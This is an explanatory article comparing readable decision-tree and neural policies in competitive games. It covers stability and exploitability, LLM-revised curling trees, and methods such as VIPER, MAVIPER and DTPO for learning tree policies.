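# Decision-tree policies and neural policies in competitive games: stability, transparency and prior knowledge

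## What are decision-tree and neural policies, and how is a competitor judged?

A computer program that plays a game needs a policy, which is a rule that maps what the program observes to the action it takes. In chess, the observation is the board position and the action is a move. In a video game, the observation may be a screen image and the action a button press. Some policies are sets of rules that a person can read, classically in the form of a decision tree. Others are neural networks, which perform a long series of calculations using numbers set by training. The choice can affect how well the program plays, how much its results vary between opponents, and whether anyone can work out what it will do next.

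Neural networks have won the most famous victories. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, a result experts had thought was at least ten years away. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. The policies discussed here mostly choose actions directly from observations, without search.

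### From observation to action

A decision-tree policy chooses an action by testing features, which are named quantities such as the height of a ball or the distance to a target. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which of two branches to follow. The branches lead to further tests and finally to a leaf, which holds the action.

Take a simple paddle game like Pong. The policy moves a paddle up or down at the right-hand edge of a screen 100 units high, and the paddle has to meet the ball. Suppose there are three features: the ball's horizontal speed (positive when the ball is coming towards the paddle), the gap (the ball's height minus the paddle's height) and the paddle's own height. An invented tree for this game could read:

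```
if ball_speed > 0:
    if gap > 0:            UP
    else:                  DOWN
else:
    if paddle_height > 50: DOWN
    else:                  UP
```

Suppose the ball is at height 70, approaching at speed 3, and the paddle is at height 40. The speed is above 0, so the first branch applies. The gap is 30, also above 0, so the action is UP. Once the paddle has returned the ball, the speed is −3 and the other branch applies. If the paddle is now at height 68, it moves DOWN, back towards the middle.

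This tree has depth two, because the longest path from the first test to a leaf passes through two tests. A full tree of depth D has 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes, according to *SPOT*, which presents a method for computing such trees (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025). A full tree of depth two therefore has seven nodes (three tests and four leaves), while one of depth ten has 2,047. A person can follow any one path through the larger tree in ten comparisons, but few people could keep the whole tree in their head.

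The small tree also has faults. When the ball is exactly level with the paddle, the gap is 0, the test fails and the paddle moves DOWN, so it jitters around the right height instead of waiting there. When the ball is about to bounce off the top wall, the paddle moves toward the ball's current height rather than the height at which it will arrive, because no feature gives the arrival point. The gap itself comes from human insight, since a tree limited to the two raw heights would need many tests to make the same comparison.

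Real trees for Pong look much like this one. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) print one in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. It has six if-tests, several of which use the difference between two coordinates, such as the player's height minus the ball's. They produced the tree by distillation, which means training a simpler policy to copy a neural policy, called the teacher.

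A neural policy could take the same three features. Each unit in the first layer multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer produces one score per action. The program then takes the action with the highest score, or turns the scores into probabilities and samples an action from them. With two hidden layers of 64 units, even this toy policy has about 4,500 adjustable numbers, none of which has a meaning like "the ball is above the paddle". Neural policies usually have thousands to millions of these numbers, according to *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of tree policies for several interacting agents.

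Programmatic policies are a broader class of readable policy. They are ordinary code and may contain loops, memory and arithmetic as well as if-then tests. In the paddle game, such a program could store the ball's last two positions, extend the line through them, reflect it off the wall and send the paddle to the point of arrival. A plain tree can do that only if somebody supplies the arrival point as a feature.

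Neural policies for games usually come from reinforcement learning. The policy acts, the game returns a reward, such as a point scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm typically tries to maximise a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.9, a point scored ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point scored now.

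Reinforcement learning is a way to produce a policy, while a decision tree is a form a policy can take. A person can write a tree by hand, or an algorithm can learn one. Comparisons between "trees" and "reinforcement learning" often change both the policy's form and how it was produced.

### What an opponent changes

Plaat notes that most books on reinforcement learning deal with a single agent that finds a path or plans a robot's movements. The standard mathematics behind them assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but an opponent can adapt to exploit an agent's weaknesses. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman explained that the single-agent case always has a policy that no other policy beats from any starting state, while a game may have none, because how well a policy does depends on the opponent.

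The opponent is in effect part of the environment, and its behavior can change. In standard Pong, for example, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9% correlated, so a policy can play well by watching the opponent's paddle and ignoring the ball. Kohler and colleagues describe a modified version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Many policies that had learned the original game fail in this version, although the rules and physics are the same.

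The simplest competitive setting is the two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that holding one player's policy fixed turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem for the other player. The solution is the best response, the strategy that does best against that fixed opponent. Ordinary reinforcement learning can search for it.

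Repeatedly computing a best response to the previous best response can fail to produce a strong player. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a game in which rangers guard the gates of a park and poachers try to enter. Suppose there are two gates and the rangers begin by defending gate 2. The poachers' best response is to attack gate 1. The rangers' best response to that is to defend gate 1, the poachers then attack gate 2, and the rangers go back to defending gate 2. The loop never reaches the strategy that always wins for the rangers, which is to defend both gates.

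Self-play, in which a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself, carries a similar risk. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a known problem in which the policy overfits to one opponent and loses its ability to beat past versions. A common remedy is to train against a pool of all the old versions. However, in a card-game experiment in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), training against the current self did slightly better than training against saved earlier selves, because the latter used part of the training budget on mistakes the policy had already learned to punish. The more varied pool might still produce a more robust player after longer training, according to the paper.

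### Three meanings of "stable"

People often praise a policy for being stable across opponents, and they can mean quite different things by it. Here are two invented policies and their win rates against the same four opponents:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent 1 | 52% | 60% |
| Opponent 2 | 53% | 75% |
| Opponent 3 | 54% | 85% |
| Opponent 4 | 55% | 95% |
| Average | 53.5% | 78.75% |
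| Best minus worst | 3 points | 35 points |
| Worst case | 52% | 60% |

B does better than A against all four opponents, so nobody choosing a player for a tournament with them would pick A. Yet A is far more stable if "stable" means a small spread, since its results vary by 3 points and B's vary by 35. By that definition, a policy that loses every game is perfectly stable, because its results don't vary.

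"Stable" can also mean that a policy does well in its worst case, against its hardest opponent in the set. B is better by this measure, 60% to 52%. Littman adopts a worst-case standard for games and notes that it favours cautious policies that can hold any opponent to a draw over daring ones that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others.

The third meaning is low exploitability, which the table does not show. Exploitability is how much an opponent gains by switching to a best response, and the best response may be an opponent outside the set. Suppose a rival trains a new challenger against each policy, and B's win rate falls to 20% while A's falls only to 48%. A is then harder to exploit, although it did worse than B against all four original opponents.

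A policy can beat a fixed opponent almost every time and still win no games against one trained to beat it, as happened in Littman's experiments with soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two policies from Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, won 99.4% and 99.5% of their games against a random player, and one of them also won 76.3% against a hand-built set of rules. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger against it. Both policies won none of those games. Two policies from a variant of Q-learning designed for the worst-case opponent won 35.0% and 37.5% against challengers trained in the same way. All four policies were lookup tables rather than trees or networks, so this weakness is not specific to either form.

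Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, compared programs' worst results against a field of opponents with their exploitability. They took 43 programs from old rock-paper-scissors competitions, most of them hand-written, and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. On average, the opponent in the field that did best against a program beat it by 316 points. When the researchers trained several learning algorithms against each program separately, the best of these won by 420 points. So a test against a fixed field, even a varied one, can miss much of a policy's weakness.

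Average strength is also a separate matter. One program in that field, Phasenbott, won by 232 points on average but lost by 112 to the opponent it did worst against. Another, Shofar, won by only 152 on average but never lost by more than 17. Which is better depends on the opponents they will face.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the need to mix

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The expected score is 0 when both sides play perfectly, so a policy's exploitability is the average score its best response earns against it.

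Against a player who always chooses rock, the best response is to always choose paper. It wins every round, so the player's exploitability is 1 per round, the maximum, or 1,000 over a match of 1,000 rounds. Against a player who chooses rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, the best response is to always choose rock. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so the exploitability is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round.

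Only the uniform mix, one third each, has exploitability 0. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the player's expected score is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These three scores always add up to 0, so at least one is negative unless all are 0, which happens only when r = p = s. Lanctot and colleagues measured an exploitability of 9.31 over 1,000 rounds for the uniform mix, rather than 0, because they took the maximum over many noisy results.

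The uniform mix also only breaks even on average, even against a player who always chooses rock. Low exploitability protects a player against strong opponents but doesn't help it take advantage of weak ones. Exploitability also doesn't distinguish well between imperfect players. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, and they suggest also looking at how hard it is to learn the winning reply. Nobody can compute exact exploitability in large games such as Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points. Researchers instead train a challenger and report how well it does. This gives a lower limit on exploitability, because a challenger that fails may just have had too little training.

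An ordinary decision tree is deterministic because the same features always lead to the same leaf, and each leaf holds one action. A tree without memory therefore plays rock-paper-scissors like the player who always chooses rock. Every deterministic attack in grid soccer also has a perfect defence, which is why Littman's Q-learning policies could not score against their challengers.

A decision tree can randomise if its leaves hold probabilities instead of single actions. For example, a tree consisting of one leaf with a probability of one third on each choice plays rock-paper-scissors unexploitably. A player can also keep several deterministic trees and draw one at random before each game. A neural policy that always takes its highest-scoring action is as deterministic as any tree. Deterministic play, by either kind of policy, is a handicap in games where the players move at the same time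 or hide information. In games with alternating turns and nothing hidden, such as noughts and crosses, some deterministic policy is always as good as the best randomised one.

### A common view, in four parts

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) state a common view of the choice between decision trees and neural policies in the introduction to *RL-LLM-DT*, a paper on a computer curling game. They write that policies from reinforcement learning often struggle with stability against unfamiliar opponents, while decision trees play stably against diverse opponents and have a structure that makes them easier to interpret. They add that trees need extensive prior knowledge, and without it are prone to errors in rare or unforeseen situations that the rules do not cover properly. The paper cites no evidence for these claims.

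The claim about stability could refer to spread, worst case or exploitability, and a tree could do well on one and badly on another. Transparency depends on size as well as form. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) argues that a readable policy must also be compact enough for a person to read and simulate. The need for prior knowledge is clear when a person writes the rules. It is much less clear when an algorithm learns the tree, although somebody has usually still chosen the features. The jittering paddle shows how easily a hand-written rule can contain an edge-case error, but a neural policy can also fail in situations its training did not cover, so tests need to compare how often each kind of policy fails in such cases.

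## What did the curling experiments behind the claim show?

The experiments that Lin and colleagues report alongside this view all use one simulated game of curling. The game runs on Jidi, an online platform that ranks game-playing programs by their results against one another. *AI-Olympics*, by the platform's organisers, Wang, Song and colleagues, describes the game's physics engine, which simulates bouncing circles in two dimensions and is also used for wrestling, football and billiards.

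### How the game works

Two teams have four stones each and take turns throwing them towards a target point. Stones bounce off the walls and off each other, losing some speed each time. A player can push a stone only until it crosses a red line, and after that it slides freely. After all the stones have been thrown, the team with the stone closest to the target scores a point for each of its stones that is closer than the other team's nearest stone. If Red's stones finish at distances 1, 3 and 6 and Blue's nearest stone is at 4, Red scores two points. A match consists of two games, with the order of throwing swapped for the second, and the team with the higher total wins.

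A program receives only an image of the 30 by 30 square of cells in front of it. Lin and colleagues turned this image into coordinates by template matching, which slides a small picture of a stone across the image and records where it fits. They also simplified the throw, because a stone's path after the red line depends only on its position and velocity as it crosses. A policy picks a starting position, an angle and a force, and keeps them fixed until the stone reaches the line.

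Both the trees and the neural policies received the coordinates instead of the image. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that neither had to learn to interpret images, and the ability to do that is one of the main reasons to use a neural network.

### A neural opponent that looks for flaws

A finished tree is a fixed opponent, so reinforcement learning can search for a best response to it. If a neural policy trained this way learns to win, its games show where the tree is weak. Reinforcement learning can therefore test the tree's rules even if nobody ends up using the neural policy itself.

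In *Mastering Curling with RL-revised Decision Tree*, Lin, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a neural policy against their decision tree to find its flaws, then revised the tree by hand. The 2024 project also used a neural policy to find flaws, but had a language model revise the tree.

The new loop begins with a tactic described in words. In the first tree, the tactic was to throw to the centre if the opponent had no stones on the ice, and otherwise to hit one of the opponent's stones. A language model turned this into Python code and added an unrequested fallback, which protects the team's own stones when there is no clear shot. If the team has no stones to protect either, the printed code makes no throw.

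Strictly speaking, the result is a programmatic policy rather than a plain tree. The top level is a branching set of tests, but within each branch the code loops over starting positions and stones until it finds an unblocked path, then calls a routine such as "hit stone" or "throw to center". Much of the knowledge of how to aim a throw appears to be in those routines, which the language model could use without working out any angles itself.

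Next comes the neural tester. It receives the stones' coordinates and the number of stones each side has left, and it gives a probability to each of a fixed set of throws, sampled evenly from the possible ones. It trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. For each throw, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the throw turned out than expected. It also computes the ratio of the throw's new probability to its old one. It then maximises the average of

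min(ratio × A, clipped ratio × A),

where the clipped ratio can't go below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good throw had a probability of 10%. PPO gains nothing by raising that above 12% in one update, so a lucky batch of games can't transform the whole policy. Several processes play games in parallel and send the results to a single learner, until the neural policy's win rate against the tree levels off.

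A language model then critiques the tree, using the rules, the available routines, the tree's description and code, and records of games the tree lost. After the first round, it observed that the neural policy kept knocking the tree's stones away and placing its own near the centre, while the tree reacted to each position without planning ahead. It proposed that the tree aim at the opposing stone closest to the centre, or at one whose removal would put the team in the lead. On the last throw, it proposed that the tree protect a lead, or take a risk to score if it was behind. The language model coded these tactics, and a neural policy trained against the new tree.

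### Results on the ladder

Lin and colleagues submitted three successive trees to Jidi's curling ladder, where 34 teams had entered programs. They compared these trees with the best tree from the 2023 project.

| Program | Score (out of 1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 0.47 | 9 |
| Second tree | 0.90 | 2 |
| Third tree | 0.93 | 1 |
| Human-designed tree (2023 project) | 0.80 | 3 |

Almost all the improvement came from the first revision, which added 0.43, while the second added 0.03. The first tree had an obvious weakness. It hit the first opposing stone it found a clear path to, however far that stone was from the target. Lin and colleagues didn't test the new tactics one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered most.

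The final tree is more complicated than the human one. It accounts for how many stones remain and chooses between attack and protection according to the state of the game. Early on it tends to hit the opponent's stones, and on the last throw it prioritizes protecting its own. Unlike the human tree, it also tends to ignore opposing stones far from the centre.

The human tree had already been through a neural tester, so the comparison is mainly between two ways of revising a tree. The result favours the language model, but it rests on one run of the loop and one human design. Lin and colleagues also didn't run the loop without the neural tester. The language model might have improved the weak first tree a good deal just from a second try, without seeing any lost games.

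### Does this support the claim about stability?

The ladder gives good evidence that one rule-based program can play well against opponents it has never faced. The critic's inputs included no ladder games, so the loop could not tune the trees to those opponents.

It gives much less evidence about stability. Each tree has one overall score, with no results for separate opponents, so the spread and the worst case are unknown. If the score is the share of matches won, the third tree's 0.93 could mean that it won 93% of its matches against every opponent, or that it won every match against 31 opponents and lost every match to the other two, which would give almost the same score.

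The bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues report no neural policy of their own on the ladder. They write that policy models "tend to perform poorly" against opponents absent from their training, and that trees are less prone to overfitting, but they measure neither. They also don't say which of the other programs on the ladder were neural, though some may well have been. Jidi held a separate curling contest in spring 2022 with 103 participants. When Wang and colleagues asked several entrants in the wider competition series about their methods, the answers included reinforcement learning, self-play and hand-written heuristics, often in combination. The third tree may therefore have beaten several neural policies. But without knowing which they were or how well they were trained, we can't tell from its rank whether neural policies as a group do worse against unfamiliar opponents.

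The neural policies inside the loop would have been poor representatives anyway, because each was trained to beat one particular tree. Such a policy may do badly against other opponents, just as always choosing paper beats rock but loses to scissors. A tree written to beat a single opponent would have the same weakness.

### What the neural testers found

The testers' results provide some evidence about exploitability, or at least a lower bound on it. Lin and colleagues report that the neural policy took longer to learn to beat each successive tree, which they interpret as a sign that the trees were getting stronger.

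That is reasonable but limited, and close to the extra measure that Timbers and colleagues suggested. Training time measures how hard a tree's weakness is to find, but a tree that takes longer to beat can still lose nearly every game once the challenger has found it. The final win rate measures that damage.

The loop could end when the neural policy found no more flaws in the tree or when the language model could no longer improve it, and it ended for the second reason. After the third tree had reached first place, the critic proposed a fourth, but its code differed from the third's only in the comments. The critic works from lost games, so the neural policy was evidently still winning at least some games against the best program on the ladder. First place showed that the tree did better than the other entrants, but not how badly a purpose-built opponent could beat it.

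Lin and colleagues blame the language model's limited knowledge of this unusual curling game. The code suggests that the model also had no direct way to carry out advice about planning ahead, because its routines were for hitting, protecting and throwing to the centre. The critic advised the third tree to throw stones to positions that would set up a good throw later, but when the centre is crowded, the printed code just looks for an opposing stone it can hit. For the fourth tree, the critic added more advice of this kind, about checking for a hit or block on the next turn before committing to a throw, and the code didn't change at all.

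This fits what the common view says about prior knowledge quite well. Lost games continued to accumulate, but the tree stopped improving once neither the language model nor the routines could supply what it needed next.

### Later versions of the loop

Later projects have kept the language model as coder and critic but dropped the neural tester. Two of the curling researchers, Yue Deng and Jian Zhao, worked on one of them, *LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote decision-tree scripts for small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The critic reads error messages, win rates and damage statistics from the battles themselves. The scripts won all ten test battles on 17 maps and nine out of ten on two more, but the method never found a winning script for the remaining four maps. The failures are hard to predict from the number of units on each side alone. A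 script with eight marines beat nine in 90% of battles, while no script with five marines beat six.

Each script faces the same game-controlled enemy during revision and in the final test, so these results don't show how it would perform against an unfamiliar opponent. Deng and colleagues suggest reversing the curling setup in future work by having language models write adversarial scripts for neural policies to train against.

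*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used another Jidi game, wrestling, in which each player tries to knock the other's ball out of a ring. It replaced the single neural opponent with a pool of earlier programs. A language model reads the match logs and revises the code until the new program wins more than 60% of its matches against the pool, and then the program joins the pool. In principle, this should protect against fixing one weakness by creating another, because a revision has to work against several styles of play.

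The pool may be less varied in practice, because programs with higher Elo ratings, a measure of strength based on past results, are more likely to be chosen as opponents. The published formula makes a program's chance of selection proportional to e raised to the power of its rating. A program rated ten points above another would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so the top-rated program would nearly always be the opponent unless the code first scales the ratings down.

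After 20 rounds, the resulting program won all ten matches against each of four other programs. One of these moved at random, and language models had written the other three with simpler prompting methods. Lv and colleagues report neither a comparison with a neural policy nor a position on Jidi's ladder, so the question from the curling work remained open.

### A test that would answer the question

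In a proper test, trees and neural policies would play the same outside opponents. The neural policies would need to train by self-play or against a varied pool, because training against one tree would handicap them. Both sides would need the same coordinates and stone counts, and ideally the same aiming routines. The test would also need several trees and several separately trained neural policies, since a single pair could differ by luck. The researchers could use the results against each opponent to calculate the average, the spread and the worst case. To estimate exploitability, they could train new challengers against every entrant, with equal training budgets. Lin and colleagues already had much of what they needed, including the training system and a ladder open to submissions.

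The closest match among the later work, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses other games. It starts from a standard training scheme that builds up a set of policies. At each step, the scheme finds the strongest mixture of the policies so far and adds a best response to it. Reinforcement learning normally produces this best response as a neural policy. Hennes and colleagues had a language model write it as a program instead, and tested both versions against the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues had used.

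Over matches of 1,000 rounds, the neural version lost by 109 points on average and by 423 against its hardest opponent. Of the versions that wrote programs, the one with the best balance between average and worst-case results won by 160 points on average and lost by 38 at worst. In repeated Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, the best program-writing version again did better than the neural version on both measures, though against only three opponents.

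This is evidence for readable code over one common way of training a neural policy, but it is weaker evidence for trees. The highest-scoring rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors and tracks which ones are working, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the language model had probably read about strategies for the game. They also tested a second kind of neural player, a language model that predicts the opponent's next move in every round. It won by 193 points on average and lost by 67 at worst, so overall it did about as well as the best program-writing version. Being a neural network therefore can't by itself explain why the first neural player did so badly.

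## How are tree policies learned, and how much performance do they give up?

People and language models wrote the curling trees rule by rule. An algorithm can also learn a tree from experience of the game, without anyone supplying the tactics. This is harder than training a neural network, because the standard method for training networks doesn't work on trees.

### Why gradient descent fails on a tree

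Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each number in a policy would affect the score, then adjusts every number slightly to improve the score. It relies on small changes in the numbers causing small changes in behavior.

In a tree, by contrast, a small change to a threshold usually leaves the action unchanged. The invented paddle tree from earlier moves the paddle down if its height is above 50 and up otherwise. If the paddle is at height 40, lowering the threshold from 50 to 41 changes nothing, because the action is still UP. At 39 the action flips to DOWN. The slope that gradient descent needs is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist at the jump. The choice of feature is a bigger obstacle, because a node tests either the paddle's height or the ball's speed, with nothing in between. Changing a test near the top also sends some observations down different branches,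 where the later tests may not suit them.

Ordinary tree-learning algorithms don't use gradients. The best known, CART, dates from 1984. It starts from a table of examples with the right answer for each, tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that best separates the answers, and then repeats the process on each side of the split. Reinforcement learning provides rewards instead of right answers, and they often arrive long after the move that earned them.

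### Copying a neural teacher

One way to train a tree policy is to train a neural policy first, called the teacher, and use its actions as labels. The simplest version records the teacher's games and fits a tree to them. But these games contain only situations the teacher gets into. When a small tree makes mistakes, it ends up in situations the teacher would have avoided, and it has no examples of how to recover.

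This may explain a poor result in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where Silva, Killian and colleagues fitted an ordinary tree to recorded play by their best model in cart-pole. In this standard test, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The model scored the maximum of 500, and the tree scored 66.3.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, gathers states from the tree's own play instead. It builds on an earlier imitation method called DAGGER and works as follows:

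1. The teacher plays some games, and the algorithm records each state with the teacher's action.
2. The algorithm draws a training set from the record, choosing states where more is at stake more often.
3. CART fits a tree to this training set.
4. The tree plays some games. The algorithm labels each state the tree reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there.
5. The new examples join the old ones, and the process returns to step 2.
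6. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the tree that did best in testing.

The measure of what is at stake in a state s is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the policy takes action a in state s and the teacher chooses every later action. V(s) is the total if the teacher also chooses the first action, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose a state has two actions with values of 10 and 9.8. The teacher takes the better one, so V is 10 and the weight is 0.2. In another state the values are 10 and −5, so the weight is 15. VIPER samples the second state 75 times as often because a mistake there loses far more reward.

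Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a 99-step game on a row of positions. The teacher walks left and turns off at one particular position to collect a reward of 99. Another reward, worth 98.5, is at the far right end. Suppose the student is so simple that it can only always go left or always go right. If it always goes left, it matches the teacher at every step but one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Always going right earns 98.5, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. A method that minimizes disagreements would therefore choose the student that always goes left.

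The weighting also gives a better theoretical guarantee. If the student is accurate in the high-stakes states, its total shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the game, while under DAGGER's guarantee it can grow with the square of the length. But the proof relies on a kind of error measure that trees don't have, so VIPER uses the weighting as a rule of thumb for trees.

In Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER 3,459. The teacher used screen images, while the tree used features such as the ball's position and velocity, so a tree doesn't need the same inputs as its teacher.

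Later work casts doubt on how general this saving is. Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted copying did about equally well on average, for a given number of nodes, in INTERPRETER, the method that produced the six-test Pong tree mentioned earlier. The possible reasons they suggest include that their trees use different kinds of test and that their teachers' action values may be inaccurate. When a teacher has no action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead, which is a good substitute only if the teacher is most certain in the states where the choice of action matters most.

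### Copying a whole team

A team of agents needs trees that work together. Milani and colleagues' first method, IVIPER, is a straightforward extension of VIPER that trains each agent's tree separately while the other agents use their neural policies. This suits a team in which only one agent switches to a tree. If all the agents switch, each tree has learned to rely on neural partners that are no longer there.

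The main method, MAVIPER, grows the agents' trees together. In each round, all the agents play with their current trees, and the neural teachers label the states the agents reach. MAVIPER weights each state for an agent by how much that agent would lose by taking its worst action instead of the teacher's, averaged over what the other agents might do.

The algorithm then grows the agents' trees in turn, one level at a time, until all of them reach the depth limit. Before choosing each new test, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded state by fitting a provisional tree to the data at the relevant branch. It then discards any state in which more than one agent would choose wrongly. One agent's correct move is often useless if its partners choose wrongly, so the few tests in each small tree are used for situations where the team can succeed.

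This made a large difference in a game called physical deception, in which two defenders know which of two targets is real and must cover both to keep an adversary from reaching the real one. MAVIPER's defenders each used mostly features of a different target. Both of IVIPER's defenders relied mainly on features of the real target, which leaves the other uncovered and makes it easier for the adversary to guess which is real. Against the neural adversary, defenders using trees of depth four succeeded in 76% of games with MAVIPER and 32% with IVIPER, compared with 90% for neural defenders.

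Milani and colleagues also replaced one neural agent at a time with a tree of depth six. They ran the tree-learning algorithms ten times and tested each policy over 100 games. Teams with one MAVIPER tree kept more than 75% of the all-neural team's performance in all three environments. The same was true of IVIPER, except when its tree replaced the adversary in physical deception. Where the replaced agent had teammates, these ratios may overstate how well the tree performed, because neural teammates could make up for some of its errors.

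### Can we bound what the copy loses?

*RGMDT* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much reward a tree of a given size loses compared with its teacher. The bound builds on the fact that each leaf assigns one action to every observation that reaches it. This loses little reward if the teacher values the actions similarly in all those observations.

The similarity measure is the cosine distance between two observations' lists of action values, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. The distance is about 0.0035 between (10, −5) and (10, −4), which point in nearly the same direction, but 1.8 between (10, −5) and (−5, 10), close to the maximum of 2. If one leaf contains observations with these last two lists, its single action will be a bad choice for one of them.

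Let ε be the average distance between each observation's list and the average list in its leaf. The bound is then

J(teacher) − J(tree) ≤ O( n · Qmax · √( ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1) ) ),

where J is the expected reward, n is the number of agents, L is the maximum number of leaves and Qmax is the length of the longest list, treated as a vector. Extra leaves help in two ways. The observations in each leaf become more alike, which lowers ε, and the number under the division sign rises. It rises slowly, though. Going from 7 leaves to 31 takes it from 2 to 4, so with ε unchanged the bound falls by only 29%.

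The formula doesn't give the loss for a particular tree, because the O( ) hides an unknown constant. The role of L is also unclear, because the evaluation section of the same paper multiplies ε by the logarithm instead of dividing ε by it. The more dependable idea is that a tree loses little performance when its leaves group observations that call for the same action.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that groups observations by their action values and then finds splits to separate the groups. Each split combines many features, which makes it harder to read than an ordinary single-feature test. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their trees scored 777 with 64 nodes and 80,000 training samples, while the best of three standard tree methods scored 453. With 800,000 samples, their score fell to 459, slightly below the 490 of a random forest, which combines many trees.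 The results varied a lot between runs, but it is still odd that ten times as much data didn't help.

### The best copy may not be the best tree

All these methods score a tree by how closely it imitates a teacher. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) argues that the tree that best imitates a neural policy may be very different from the tree that earns the most reward.

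VIPER's weighting only partly accounts for how much different mistakes matter. Suppose a state has three actions worth 10, 9.9 and −5. VIPER gives the state a weight of 15, the difference between the best and worst actions. But it then counts the second action as just as wrong as the third, although choosing it loses only 0.1. A small tree might use one of its few tests to avoid that tiny loss.

The teacher may also use a strategy that a small tree can't carry out. For example, a neural policy might take a narrow, twisting shortcut. A tree with three tests may copy most of the turns and still crash, while another tree of the same size could have taken the longer, straight road. The teacher never takes that road, so its games contain no examples of it.

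### Training a tree on reward directly

The alternative is to get around the gradient problem. Silva and colleagues did this in 2020 by softening the tree during training. Instead of sending an observation down one branch, a soft node sends a share of it down each. The share going to the "true" branch is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))),

where x is the list of features, β gives each feature a weight, φ is the threshold and α controls how sharp the decision is. Take a node that tests only the gap between ball and paddle, with β and α equal to 1 and a threshold of 0. A gap of 2 sends 88% down the "true" branch and a gap of 2.1 sends 89%. Small changes now have small effects, so gradient descent works.

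They recommend training soft trees with policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly, instead of Q-learning, which estimates action values. In a four-state example where the best threshold was 2.5, Q-learning had five points at which training could stall, and only one was at the best threshold. The policy gradient had only one such point, at 2.465.

A soft tree isn't readable, because every node can combine all the features and every leaf contributes to the result. Silva and colleagues therefore hardened the tree after training, keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and the most likely action at each leaf. This can reverse decisions. Suppose a soft node tests whether 0.6 × speed + 0.5 × angle is above 0. With a speed of −1 and an angle of 2, the total is 0.4, so the answer is yes. The hardened node tests only whether the speed is above 0, so the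 answer becomes no.

Hardening the tree barely changed its score in cart-pole, from 500 to 499.5. In lunar lander, where a policy fires engines to land a spacecraft, the tree's score fell from 97.9 to −88, while a neural policy scored 87.7. In a wildfire-tracking simulation, the hardened tree still beat the neural policy, scoring −36.4 against −86.7.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduces DTPO, a method that uses gradients without softening the tree. DTPO calculates how the action probabilities in each state should change, rather than how the thresholds should change, and then fits a new tree to the improved probabilities.

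DTPO starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs the tree for 10,000 steps and estimates whether each action did better or worse than expected. If UP had a probability of 50% in some state and did well there, its target probability might become 60%. A tree-fitting algorithm like CART then builds a new tree that matches all the targets as closely as it can. DTPO keeps the new tree only if it improves the training objective, and repeats this process for 1,500 rounds. Every tenth round, it tests a version of the tree that always takes the most likely action, and at the end it returns the best version tested.

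Because DTPO rebuilds the whole tree each time, it isn't stuck with an early mistake at the top. However, each batch must be large, because a rebuilt tree can lose anything the latest batch doesn't cover, whereas a neural network's weights retain what it learned earlier.

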